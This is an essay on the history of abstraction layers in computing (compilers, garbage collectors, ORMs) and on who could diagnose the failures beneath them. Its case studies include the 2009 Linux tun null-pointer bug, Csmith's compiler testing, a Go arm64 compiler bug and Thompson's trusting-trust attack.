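# Past abstraction shifts in computing and who could still diagnose the failures underneath

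## What an abstraction layer hides and what diagnosing beneath it requires

In computing, an abstraction layer is software or hardware that offers a simpler interface and hides how the work beneath it happens. Four such layers changed what most programmers need to know. Compilers translate source code into instructions a processor can run, and IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957. Garbage collectors find and free memory that a program no longer uses. Lisp had one by about 1960, and Java brought the idea to most working programmers after 1995. Object-relational mappers (ORMs), common from the early 2000s, turn operations on program objects into database queries. Cloud platforms rent out computing on machines the provider runs, and Amazon began renting virtual servers in 2006. Source code that language models write may be another such layer.

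*Abstraction in Computer Science* (Colburn and Shute, 2007) distinguishes hiding a detail, as programmers do, from ignoring it, as mathematicians do. Someone proving a theorem about right triangles can ignore a triangle's colour because it has no bearing on the proof. A programmer who uses a garbage collector doesn't need to think about managing memory while writing the program. But memory still fills up and has to be freed whenever the program runs, so the programmer may have to deal with it later.

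A layer also separates the people who build it from the people who use it. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), Butler Lampson defines a layer as a unit that a team or vendor can ship and a client can understand, and a platform as a big layer from a different organisation. On these definitions, the person best placed to explain a fault in the lower layer will often work for another organisation.

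### One line of code, followed downwards

A blog site built with Django, a Python web framework with its own ORM, might use the expression `entry.blog` to get the blog a post belongs to. The expression reads like a lookup of something already in memory.

Django's ORM hides when code queries the database. According to Django's *Database access optimization*, the first use of `entry.blog` fetches the blog from the database, and the second uses a saved copy. The similar-looking `entry.authors.all()` sends a query every time. The parentheses are the visible clue to the difference, but Django's template language, which developers use to lay out pages, omits them.

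The query travels to the database in SQL, a language for stating which data one wants, and the database hides how it finds that data. A single query can run in many ways that all return the same rows. *Planner/Optimizer*, a section of the manual for the popular database PostgreSQL, describes how the software chooses one. It can read a table from end to end or use an index. If the query combines tables, it has three methods of matching their rows and many possible orders in which to combine them. It estimates which plan will run fastest and uses that one. When the number of tables passes a threshold, a full comparison would take too long, so the planner uses a reasonable plan that may not be the best.

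The answer comes back and becomes a Python object, which needs memory. The runtime, the code that supports a program while it runs, allocates that memory from a private store, treating whole numbers differently from text. According to Python's documentation, the interpreter manages this store itself and "the user has no control over it".

The standard Python interpreter is in turn a program written in C, which a compiler has translated into machine instructions. David Chisnall, who works on C compilers, argues in *C Is Not a Low-Level Language*, published in Communications of the ACM, that C stopped being close to the machine decades ago, though many programmers still think of it that way. On the PDP-11, an early minicomputer, each C expression became one or two instructions. The modern compiler Clang has about two million lines of code, including the parts of its supporting library that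 it needs, and it rearranges what the programmer wrote. For example, it may turn a loop with a test inside into a test with a loop in each branch.

Below the compiled code, the operating system hides programs from one another. Each program runs as if it had its own processor and memory, although the programs take turns on the processor and occupy separate parts of the memory. The operating system also handles most of the network traffic to the database. One layer cuts messages into blocks and puts them back in order, another finds a route, and others carry the blocks across each link as electrical, optical or radio signals. Colburn and Shute remark that many programmers can query a remote database, but "very few understand the complexity of the events their programs cause".

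On a cloud platform, this operating system probably shares a physical computer with others. The provider divides one machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and rents them out separately. Customers usually cannot see which physical machine they are using, who else is on it, or whether one of its disks has begun to fail.

The processor's instruction set, commonly taken as the lowest interface available to software, is itself an abstraction. *Managed Information* (2020) lists some of what it hides, such as the translation of memory addresses and the forwarding of results between instructions. Programs read as if each instruction finished before the next began, but according to Chisnall, a modern Intel processor has up to 180 in progress at once. C code branches about every seven instructions, so to stay busy the processor has to guess the outcome of the next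 25 branches and discard work when a guess is wrong. Processors also often have three levels of cache, small fast stores that hold copies of data from main memory, and C has no way to refer to them.

The expression `entry.blog` depends on two stacks rather than one, because the database is itself a compiled program running on an operating system, usually on another rented machine. If a problem in either stack reaches the programmer at all, it appears as an ordinary-looking expression that is slow, returns the wrong result or fails.

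### Spolsky's law

A leak occurs when the lower layer's behaviour shows through in a way that the interface alone can't explain. Programmers had described leaks for years before the word caught on. In a conference talk, Kiczales (1994), a researcher at Xerox PARC, imagined using a window system to build a spreadsheet in which every cell was its own small window. The interface allows this, but it probably won't work, because the window system's designers expected a few large windows and made each one resource-intensive. This wasn't a mistake, since they had to choose whose needs to favour. The interface hid that choice, which came "shining through" as poor performance.

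Joel Spolsky named the pattern in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the protocol that makes internet connections reliable. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose blocks of data or deliver them out of order, and it hides this by checking what arrives and requesting what is missing. But repeated requests slow the connection when the network is overloaded, and no data arrives if the cable is severed.

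Spolsky concluded that when a layer leaks, only someone who knows what it was hiding can deal with the leak competently, so a tool that lets beginners skip the lower layer only postpones their need to learn it. He described training programmers on Microsoft tools that generated code at the click of a mouse. If anything went wrong, the trainees would have no idea what had happened or how to recover, so he had to teach them the underlying machinery anyway. He wrote that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". He argued that better tools therefore make it harder to become a proficient programmer, because there is more underneath to learn.

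The essay relies on examples and gives no counts, and the words "to some degree" make the law hard to refute. The programmer Jeff Atwood quotes one objection in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, that software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers gives the same results whatever multiplication the hardware provides. That seems right, though the speed will still vary with the hardware. The argument is weaker when it moves from the claim that abstractions leak to the claim that programmers must learn the layers beneath them. Every layer might leak, but so rarely that most programmers would waste their time preparing for it. And if somebody has to understand the lower layer, it need not be the programmer who runs into the leak.

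### Leaks of performance, correctness and availability

In a performance leak, the answer is right but takes too much time or memory to produce. Atwood measured one on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where fetching 48 posts the ORM's default way took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only their ID numbers and then each post individually sounds clumsier but took about half as long. The ID numbers took 260 milliseconds and each post took 3, for a total of 260 + 48 × 3 = 404 milliseconds.

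A correctness leak can make a program do the wrong thing. For example, a C compiler may leave unused gaps between the fields of a data structure. If a programmer sets the whole structure to zero and then fills in some fields, whether the gaps still hold zeros depends on the compiler and its settings. As a result, two structures with identical fields can fail a byte-by-byte comparison.

An availability leak means no answer at all, as with the cut cable under TCP.

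A leak can become a different kind of failure as it moves up through the layers, as when an outage in one layer causes a wrong result in the next. Spolsky describes a mail system that kept users' forwarding instructions on a remote file server. When the server went down, the mail software found no instructions and continued without them, and some messages were lost. Some leaks fit none of the three kinds. The processor vulnerabilities Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in 2018, let attackers observe traces of work that the processor had started on a guess and then discarded, and this could happen while programs kept running quickly and correctly.

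### Five acts that different people may perform

Dealing with a leak means noticing the failure, finding the layer it is in, explaining it, repairing it and preventing its return. One person may do all five. In large systems, these tasks are often split among people at different companies, and someone who is good at one may not be able to do the next.

To notice a failure, a person only has to have expected the system to behave differently. Any visitor can tell that a blog is slow. Wrong results are easier to miss, especially for people with mistaken beliefs about the lower layer. Chisnall cites a 2015 survey that asked C programmers, compiler writers and members of the language's standards committee about the gaps in data structures. Of those who answered, 36% were sure the gaps would hold zeros and 29% did not know. Those who were sure would have had little reason to check the gaps when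 looking for an error.

To locate the fault, someone has to see across the boundary between layers. According to the software blog The Architect Elevator, two tools make much of this possible: the stack trace, which lists the calls that led to an error, and the symbol table, which connects machine addresses to names in the source code. With them, a programmer can find many faults without reading machine instructions. They help most when a program stops. Cantrill (2018), in *The Hurricane's Butterfly*, a talk on debugging slow systems, points out that a crashing program can leave a core dump, a copy of its memory and processor registers at the time of the crash. Many failures leave the program running, and it often destroys the evidence as it runs. ACM Queue's *Hidden in Plain Sight* opens with an example from December 1997, when a new 64-processor machine from Sun Microsystems, which made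 both the hardware and the operating system, would occasionally turn mysteriously slow during a benchmark.

Scale makes the problem worse. A later article in ACM Queue considers a search that queries about 100 machines at once and has to wait for the last reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An idle test machine running one program would show almost none of this delay, so engineers have to watch the live system.

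To diagnose a failure is to explain its cause well enough to reproduce the failure or predict when it will recur. Restarting a server doesn't count, even if the trouble goes away. Tools can show what a layer normally hides. For example, Django can list the SQL it has sent, and PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows the plan it chose. But PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* warns that "Plan-reading is an art that requires some experience". Someone who has never learned how databases join tables won't be able to interpret the plan.

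Understanding a failure in a lower layer isn't enough to repair it without access to that layer. Kiczales dismissed the idea that better documentation would solve the spreadsheet problem, since knowing why the windows are slow does not make them faster. Programmers in that position tend to build their own version of whatever the lower layer does badly. He reported that an unnamed major database vendor said 35% of the code in its products existed to cope with such mismatches. The figure is second-hand, but it gives some idea of how much code working around a layer can require.

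To keep a failure from recurring, someone has to turn one person's explanation of it into a test, a safer default or a new interface. This can take a very long time. Spolsky joked that the history of the C++ language was one long attempt to plug the leaks in its handling of text.

When a hidden layer causes a failure, it is useful to know who performed each act, what tools they used, and how they had learned about that layer. The person who explained the failure matters most, because people can sometimes perform the other acts by luck or habit.

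### Two readings of the history

On one reading, lower layers become reliable enough to forget. Very few developers want to go back to assembly language, the human-readable form of machine instructions, and The Architect Elevator takes this as a sign that the layers above it work. These developers have all had to debug something, and they managed it at their own level. *Abstractions*, a Communications of the ACM column on the computing profession, states the underlying principle that the objects of an abstraction have their own logic, and using it requires no knowledge of lower-level details. On this reading, forgetting the lower layer is progress, and time spent on it is mostly wasted. But according to *An Abstraction Hierarchy Toward Productive Quantum Programming* (2024), developers who leave something to a lower layer need confidence that the layer will handle it well, and they may have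 made a major mistake if it does not.

The opposing view is that somebody must always understand what lies beneath the abstraction. Kluck and Vermeer (2017) defend a strong form of this view in *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms*. They worked at the travel site Booking.com, on software that lets staff run controlled experiments on web pages without knowing the statistics or engineering behind them. They argue that better design would not remove the pitfalls, because leaks are inherent in any platform and in certain situations its users "necessarily need to understand details of underlying systems". Atwood takes a position between the two. He thinks nobody can begin to understand an application's performance without knowing what its database is doing, but he would still keep the leaky ORM because it "beats drowning".

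The two readings conflict less than they first appear to. Most programmers may be able to forget a layer only because a few others still understand it. It is unclear how many such people are needed, and whether anything other than luck keeps replacing them. Neither reading allows for the worse case, in which the layer still leaks after the last person who could have explained it has retired.

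## Compilers and the people who found their errors

When John Backus and a small group at IBM began work on Fortran in 1954, almost all programmers wrote machine code or assembly language. Few believed that a program could do the job well, partly because existing "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, according to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). Enthusiasts had also credited these systems with almost human understanding, but users found them clumsy. When the group toured customers to describe its plans, most listeners did not believe that compiled programs would run efficiently, and they had almost no suggestions.

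The slow systems had survived because early computers were slow too. Those computers had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific work needs, so programs spent most of their time in subroutines that imitated it, and other inefficiencies were hardly noticeable. IBM's new 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster. Backus feared that customers would reject Fortran if an ordinary scientific program ran only half as fast as a hand-written version. His group therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into optimisation, which means rewriting a program to produce the same results in less time.

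One of the compiler's optimisations replaced multiplication with addition when looking up table entries. To find the entry in row I and column J of a table stored column by column, a program can multiply J by the column length and add I. But if a loop moves along a row one column at a time, each entry lies one column length after the previous one, so the program can just add that length to the previous position. Programmers used this trick routinely, but the compiler had to determine from the structure of the whole program when it was safe.

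In 1956, before IBM had shipped the compiler, its output astonished the people who had written it. Backus recalls that it made transformations he and his colleagues would not have thought of as programmers. Robert Nelson or Irving Ziller could work out how the table lookups worked, Peter Sheridan could explain a rearranged formula, and Richard Goldberg or David Sayre could explain how the code used the machine's index registers, but Backus names nobody who could explain all of the output.

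### What won the programmers over

At a later conference session, someone asked Backus why such a hostile audience had accepted Fortran so fast, and he answered that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*). Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, reports that Fortran cut coding effort at General Motors by a factor of 5 to 10. Within eight months it accounted for 40% of the load on the company's 704. By the autumn of 1958, Fortran was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the about 66 704s in use. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, say that programs with loops written in the recommended way usually compared well in speed with hand-coded ones.

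Ryckman remembered many translation errors in the first compiler, and Backus's group spent April to late summer 1957 tracing bugs that customers had run into. Hal Stern collected the telegrams, letters and phone calls, passed each problem to whoever had written the relevant section of the compiler, and sent corrections to every installation. Haldar writes in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* that compilers handled the low-level details "flawlessly", but that was not true of the first one.

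Sheldon Best wrote the section that assigned index registers, one of the most intricate in the compiler, and returned to MIT before it fully worked. Sayre and Goldberg had to study the section and draw diagrams of it before they could finish debugging it. They were well placed to do this because Sayre had discussed the design with Best and the people who wrote the neighbouring sections were still around.

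Customers could also inspect the compiler, since IBM sent each installation a complete printed listing, four or five inches thick. Ryckman recalled that it was "great sport" at General Motors to read the machine code and either admire the compiler or doubt its sanity. His colleagues could read the code because they had written assembly language until a few months earlier.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The results were wrong, and he found his mistake by studying the output and the Fortran, without needing a copy of the machine's memory. This is a single example from the people promoting the product, but it shows the kind of debugging that later became normal. Bergmair (2023) thinks the change took a very long time,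 and that programmers in languages such as C and Pascal still needed assembly language to explain failures until compilers and debuggers matured.

### Undefined behaviour

An optimisation is safe if the new program gives the same result as the old one for every input. C makes a large exception for undefined behaviour, which covers operations for which its standard sets no requirements. If an input leads the old program to perform one of these operations, the new program may do anything. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including reading from a null pointer (an address of zero, which conventionally means "nothing here") and adding to a signed whole number until it no longer fits in its space.

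*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) uses a hardware example to explain the purpose of this permissiveness. Shifting the bits of a 32-bit number with the value 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM and PowerPC processors and 1 on Intel's x86. If C guaranteed the same answer everywhere, many shifts would need an extra check. C instead leaves the result undefined, and programmers are responsible for avoiding such shifts.

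Programmers run into trouble when they rely on what the hardware does. Suppose someone wants to know whether adding 100 to `x` would overflow, and writes the test `x + 100 < x`. The test relies on an overflowing number wrapping round to a negative one, as it does on most machines. But the language leaves overflow undefined, and in every case it does define, `x + 100` is larger than `x`. The compiler can therefore treat the test as always false and delete it, along with the code meant to run when it succeeds.

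Wang and colleagues tried six checks of this sort on 12 well-known C compilers, and every compiler deleted at least one. GCC, the free compiler used to build Linux, deleted one of the six in its 2001 version, two in 2006, three in 2007 and five in 2013. A programmer who had learned how GCC treated these checks in 2001 would have been wrong about most of them by 2013, even though neither the program nor the relevant part of the C standard had changed. The researchers estimated that 40% of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in a release of Debian, a Linux distribution, had code that a compiler might discard in this way. Their checking tool found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed.

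They do not count these deletions as compiler bugs, because the standard allows them. Nor do they put all the blame on programmers, who would need detailed knowledge of the standard to see the problem. Undefined behaviour is therefore an awkward kind of leak in the abstraction, since it is documented, but in a standard that few programmers have read closely.

### The tun driver, 2009

Linux's tun driver lets an ordinary program send and receive network traffic as if it were a network card. In version 2.6.30 of the kernel, the core of the operating system, one of the driver's functions contained these lines:

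```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;   /* reads a field of tun */
if (!tun)                    /* is tun null? */
    return POLLERR;
```

The variable `tun` holds the address of a data structure. The first line reads a field from that structure, and the second checks whether the structure exists, which should have happened first. Since reading from a null pointer is undefined, the compiler can assume from the first line that `tun` is not null. Under that assumption the check can never find a null pointer, so GCC left it out of the machine code.

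On 4 July 2009, Kapun (2009) told the kernel's developers in *PROBLEM* that a program of a few lines could crash the kernel by opening the tun device and polling it. The crash log showed an attempt to read address 128, where the field would be if the structure began at address zero. Mariusz Kozlowski replied the next day with a patch that moved the read below the check, and David Miller, who maintained the networking code, applied it on 6 July. Nobody in the exchange discussed what the compiler had done to the check, and they didn't need to, because the mistake was visible in the C code.

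Brad Spengler, who wrote a set of security additions to Linux, found that an ordinary user could exploit the error to take over the machine. Normally there is no memory at address zero, so the first line crashes and the damage goes no further. Spengler placed memory he controlled at address zero, so the first line succeeded. The check that should then have stopped the function was gone, and the kernel carried on with data he had supplied. Linux had a setting to stop programs from using address zero, but the default policies of SELinux, a security extension, overrode it.

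Spengler published the exploit in mid-July and said that before this "no one understood the security implications" of the bug. Spengler had an interest in saying so, but the developers' messages of 4 to 6 July are consistent with the claim. The bug was also easy to explain incorrectly. *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability* (Zdrnja, 2009), written for the security training organisation SANS, initially described the missing check as a check on `sk`, and Spengler wrote in to correct it.

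Zdrnja's view that almost anyone auditing the source code would have missed the flaw seems too strong. Lawall (2009), in *[PATCH 4/5] drivers/net*, used a search tool to find places where kernel code used a pointer before checking it, and sent the tun maintainers a patch on 11 July. According to Spengler, the commercial checker Coverity had reported the tun bug months earlier, but nobody fixed it. msmeissn (2009), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, gave a plausible reason in a comment on *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2*: reading and investigating all those reports is a lot of dull work.

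The kernel's developers also changed how they compiled it when Teo's *Add '-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks' to gcc CFLAGS* turned on a GCC option that keeps such null pointer checks. Teo compiled another driver with and without the option and pointed to the two machine instructions that disappeared without it. Teo acknowledged that the proper fix was to stop using pointers before testing them, but thought the option would at least make the mistakes harder to exploit. A contributor to the kernel's mailing list had already recommended the option in 2005, after being surprised by the same optimisation.

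Years later, another developer looked at the change and could not see its purpose, reasoning that a null pointer would stop the program before it reached the check. A colleague who remembered the tun exploit had to explain it and the trick with address zero. The developer had planned to propose removing the protection, and might have done so without that explanation.

Corbet (2009), in *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2*, noted that few Linux distributions had shipped the vulnerable kernel but suspected a whole class of similar bugs. At Corbet's suggestion, Dan Carpenter wrote two scripts to look for them. Carpenter (2009), in *smatch and tun.c*, reported that perhaps 40% of the narrower script's 96 warnings and 15% of the broader script's 685 were real bugs, or roughly 40 and 100 bugs, most of them minor. Carpenter was cycling through Africa, had taken days to find enough electricity and internet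 access to send the email, and apologised for not sending proper patches.

### Csmith and CompCert

GCC had followed the rules in the tun case. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for cases where compilers broke them. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each of which prints a number summarising its final state. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If the number from one compiler's version differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method, called differential testing, is especially useful because nobody has to know the right answer beforehand.

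Comparing compilers' outputs only works if each test program has exactly one correct meaning. If a program has undefined behaviour, the compilers could all disagree and all be right. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines exist to prevent undefined behaviour. Csmith analyses each program while building it, discards unsafe fragments and adds checks around risky arithmetic.

Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang is built on. They tested 11 compilers, and every one crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, meaning they were serious enough to hold up a release. The researchers estimated the cost at under $1,000 per bug, including salaries.

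A typical bug was in the test that decides whether an optimisation is safe. The condition "x equals 0 or x is less than 5" can be shortened to "x is less than 5", because 0 is already less than 5. LLVM also shortened "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3". When x is 0, the original condition is true but the shortened one is false. The compiler had compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, which treats the bits of −3 as a very large positive number.

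At least eight times, an application developer independently reported a wrong-code bug that the researchers had already found. The researchers call this a very conservative count, since it includes only reports that compiler developers explicitly marked as duplicates, but it is still small beside the total of 325 bugs. Some developers probably met a bug and never reported it. Yang and colleagues quote an account of software vendors who dealt with miscompiled code by turning off the optimiser for one or two files, which let them ship the product without learning what went wrong. This does not always work, because 23 of the bugs appeared with optimisation switched off.

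The researchers also had to shrink the programs that exposed errors before reporting them. Csmith found the most bugs with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, and compiler developers understandably ignore a report that consists of a huge random program. Automatic shrinking tools tended to introduce undefined behaviour, so the researchers did part of the work by hand. LLVM's team often fixed bugs within hours of a report. Commercial vendors responded coolly to people who were not paying customers and might bring bad publicity, so the researchers usually reported a few errors to each vendor and then stopped.

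CompCert's developers had written a computer-checked mathematical proof that its optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found errors only in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. Six were in the unproved front end, which reads the C source. One of these made the compiler get the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` wrong. Two more involved functions that needed a lot of temporary memory, for which CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too big for the 16 bits available. Its description of the processor omitted this limit and relied on the assembler, which writes out the final machine code, to reject such numbers, as it did.

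The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, where the other compilers had most of theirs. CompCert's main developer extended the proof, partly in response to their reports, and the researchers then could not make the development version generate wrong code in about six processor-years of testing. This is strong evidence that proofs help. But CompCert did not handle all of C, though it handled a large part, and Yang and colleagues thought few developers of mainstream compilers had the skills to extend such a proof.

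Testing improved the ordinary compilers as well. In July 2019 John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a wrong result. LLVM could still have had bugs, because a random generator produces programs of a certain style, and after enough testing the surviving bugs are mostly ones that this style triggers extremely rarely or never.

### Cloudflare and the Go compiler, 2025

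Cloudflare, whose network handles 84 million web requests a second, found a compiler bug that comparing outputs would be unlikely to reveal. Its *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) describes the search in unusual detail, including the wrong turns.

A program written in Go began crashing sporadically on arm64 machines. Each crash happened while Go's runtime was unwinding the stack, which means tracing back through the memory that records which function called which. The engineers suspected rare memory corruption. The program was mostly idle and could restart harmlessly, so they left the problem alone.

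The crashes continued, and the engineers noticed that they coincided with errors that some old code raised and then recovered from. Recovering from an error in Go also unwinds the stack, and someone had already reported a similar crash to the Go project. The engineers removed the old code, and the crashes stopped. They concluded that they had avoided the problem and could wait for the Go developers to fix it.

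About a month later the crashes came back, at up to 30 a day. This time there were no recovered errors to explain them, and the engineers could find no software release or infrastructure change that matched the increase. The first theory had fit the evidence well enough that the repair based on it seemed to work.

They went back to the crash reports and found two kinds. In one, the runtime detected a break in the chain of stack frames and stopped deliberately. In the other, it followed the broken chain to an invalid address. Both suggested that the unwinding code worked properly but was reading a stack in a bad state. The investigation then stalled until someone saw that another user's crash report mentioned Netlink, a library that Cloudflare also used. The logs showed that every crash of the second kind had occurred when the runtime interrupted one Netlink function. Because Netlink bypasses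 some of Go's memory protections, the library was now a possible cause alongside the runtime, but reading its code did not settle the question.

A core dump did. In a debugger, the engineers could see exactly where the interrupted function had paused, which was between these two instructions:

```
ADD $80, RSP, RSP
ADD $(16<<12), RSP, RSP
```

RSP is the stack pointer, the processor register that marks the function's place on the stack. Before a function returns, it adds the size of its temporary storage to the stack pointer to get back to its caller's place. This function used 65,616 bytes. An arm64 addition instruction has 12 bits for the number to be added, which allows values up to 4,095, but it can also multiply that number by 4,096. Adding 65,616 therefore takes two instructions, one for 80 and one for 16 × 4,096. The Go compiler had issued a single addition and left the assembler to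 split it.

Between the two instructions, the stack pointer was 65,536 bytes short. This did no harm unless something read the stack at that moment. But since version 1.14, Go's runtime has interrupted tasks that run for longer than about 10 milliseconds, and it can do so between any two instructions. If it interrupted a task between these two and the garbage collector then walked the stack to find which memory was still in use, the collector read meaningless data as the address of the calling function, and the program usually crashed.

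The engineers confirmed from the logs that most of the crashes had happened at that instruction. To test the explanation, they wrote a short program with no outside libraries. It repeatedly called a function with slightly more than 65,536 bytes of temporary storage while another task ran the garbage collector continuously. The program crashed in about a minute and a half, so Netlink was not the cause. The engineers sent it to the Go developers, who quickly changed the compiler so that it prepares the whole number first and adds it in one instruction.

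The engineers could reproduce the failure on demand, and by that standard the diagnosis was complete. But they had no definite explanation for why the test program crashed when compiled with Go 1.23.4 and not with 1.23.9, the version Cloudflare was running, even though the split addition was present in both.

The cause resembles the fault that Csmith had exposed in CompCert 14 years earlier. When a function needed a lot of temporary storage, both compilers passed an oversized number to the assembler. CompCert's assembler rejected it with an error message. Go's assembler accepted it and produced code that was arithmetically correct and went wrong only if it was interrupted at one precise moment. Random testing would probably have missed the bug, since the function returned the right answer whenever it returned at all. Cloudflare noticed because it ran the code on so many machines.

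The people who explained the bug maintained a network service and were not compiler specialists by trade. They had to learn parts of the runtime that Go programmers rarely think about. They could do so because Go's source code is public, the core dump had preserved the evidence, other users had posted their own crash reports, and their employer was willing to pay for the weeks of work it took, even though the crashes were causing little trouble.

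### A compiler that hides its own fault

All of these errors were accidents, and each left some trace for a person to follow. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deliberate fault that would leave no trace in the source code. The lecture starts from the fact that developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need the old version to build the new one.

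Suppose an attacker changes a C compiler so that it adds a secret password of the attacker's choosing whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this change. So the attacker adds a second change, which inserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this version once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source. The source is now clean, but every compiler that people build from it with the installed version still contains both changes.

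Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from a program they have reason to distrust. The same attack could hide in an assembler or in the processor's internal code, where it would be even harder to find. Someone could in principle find the attack in a compiler by reading its machine code, but a modern compiler has far too much machine code for one person to read.

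David A. Wheeler's reply, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, tests a suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, T, with an independent origin. T first compiles A's source code. The resulting program will not match A byte for byte, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source specifies. That program then compiles A's source again. If A has not been tampered with, the output should be identical to A, because compilers with the same behavior produced both from the same source. A difference indicates a problem, but not necessarily an attack. When Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler, the mismatches led him to ordinary bugs.

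The method closely resembles Csmith's comparisons and depends on a similar assumption. Csmith's comparisons rely on unrelated compilers not making the same mistake, and in its tests no two compilers gave the same wrong answer. Wheeler's method relies on T not containing the same hidden changes as A. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, which is much harder than corrupting one, and a defender can repeat the test with a third. The build also has to be exactly repeatable, because a stray date or file name in the output would spoil the comparison.

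If the two copies match, Wheeler's test shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read that source code to check whether it contains anything malicious.

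## Garbage collection and the people who explained its pauses and crashes

Compilers spared programmers from writing machine instructions, but C programmers still manage memory by hand. A C program requests a block of memory with `malloc` and returns it with `free`. If the programmer forgets to return blocks, memory slowly fills up, which is called a memory leak. The term is unrelated to leaky abstractions.

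Returning a block too early is worse. *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management* (Hertz and Berger, 2005) gives the example of a program that stores the word "happy", keeps a second pointer to it, frees the block and then stores "sad". If the new word lands in the old block, the second pointer now leads to "sad". Programmers call this error use after free. In a double free, the program returns the same block twice, and the allocator may then give it to two parts of the program at once.

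A tracing garbage collector determines which objects to free. It starts from the roots, which are the references a program can always get at, such as global variables and the variables of functions that are still running. It follows each root to an object, follows that object's references to further objects, and marks everything it reaches. Then it frees the unmarked objects. The program cannot use an object after the collector frees it, because it has no way to reach an unmarked object. It also cannot free an object twice, because it never frees anything itself.

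A program can often reach objects it will never use again. If a programmer forgets to remove finished orders from a list, the collector has to keep them all. Hertz and Berger found that freeing objects right after their last use, instead of when they became unreachable, reduced memory use by at most 15%. But their test programs presumably didn't have leaks like this one, and on a busy server such a list can grow until memory runs out.

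### How a healthy server can look dead

The figures in this example are illustrative. A server holds 2 GB of live data, has a memory limit of 4 GB and allocates 500 MB per second, nearly all of which soon becomes garbage. The spare 2 GB fills up in 4 seconds, and the collector has to run. If it traces 1 GB per second, it needs 2 seconds to get through the live data. A simple collector stops the program for those 2 seconds, because otherwise the program would change references while the collector was following them. A monitoring system that expects a heartbeat, a brief signal that the server is running, every second would mark the server as dead. If it then restarted the server, it would destroy most of the evidence of what had happened.

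Raising the limit to 6 GB would make the collector run every 8 seconds instead of every 4, but each pause would still last 2 seconds because its length depends on how much live data the collector must trace. Generational collectors shorten most pauses by checking new objects often and old ones rarely, since most objects become garbage soon after the program creates them.

Concurrent collectors do most of their tracing while the program runs and stop it only briefly. To track references that change meanwhile, they add extra instructions, called barriers, to the program's reads and writes. In *System Design and Innovation*, a 2025 lecture, McKinley says that these barriers have high overhead and that it "was not well measured". In the example, a concurrent collector would probably let the heartbeats through. But the program would allocate another 1 GB during a 2-second trace, so the collector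 would have to start while at least that much memory was free. If it started too late, the program would still have to wait for memory.

*Catalpa* (2025) compared an experimental collector of that name with ZGC and Shenandoah, two concurrent collectors for Java, on a single benchmark. The Java collectors finished sooner, but they used 8 to 12 times as much memory as the live data required, and the program still stalled. Catalpa's developers ran the comparison themselves and left the Java collectors on their default settings.

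### What collection costs

Java programs contain no calls to `free`, so researchers couldn't switch off the collector to measure its overhead. Hertz and Berger ran each program twice. In the first run, they recorded when the program last used each object and when it could last have reached it. In the second, a simulated computer freed each object at one of those moments, as if a programmer with perfect foresight had written the calls.

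A generational collector ran as fast as this manual version when it had five times as much memory. It was 17% slower on average with three times as much, and about 70% slower with twice as much. When physical memory ran short and the computer had to use the disk, garbage collection was about ten times slower than manual management. The experiment leaves out the mistakes that real programmers make with `free`, and avoiding those mistakes is a large part of the case for having a collector.

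Garbage collectors have changed a great deal since 2005. In *Rethinking Java Performance Analysis*, Blackburn, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the five collectors in a 2023 version of Java on 22 programs and calculated a lower bound on each one's overhead. The collector with the lowest overhead, which was also the oldest (1998), added at least 15% to processor time, even with six times the minimum memory. Newer collectors, which aim for shorter delays, added more, up to 63% with generous memory.

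The researchers were more troubled that these costs had "largely gone unnoticed". They blamed their own field, which had mostly measured elapsed time and pause lengths. A collector can use idle processors without making the program take longer, so elapsed time can miss much of the cost. Pause lengths are also a poor guide to how long users wait. Even specialists had therefore overlooked part of what the collector was doing, though nothing had failed. Inside Java's *Dissecting the CPU-Memory Relationship in Garbage Collection* (2026) introduced a new interface in OpenJDK 26, a 2026 version of Java, that reports the collector's processor time.

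### Discord's two-minute spikes

The chat service Discord had a more visible problem with a program, written in Go, that tracks which messages each user has read. Discord consults it whenever someone connects, sends a message or reads one. *Why Discord is switching from Go to Rust* (Discord, 2020) reports that the program was fast most of the time but slowed down sharply about every two minutes, while processor use jumped.

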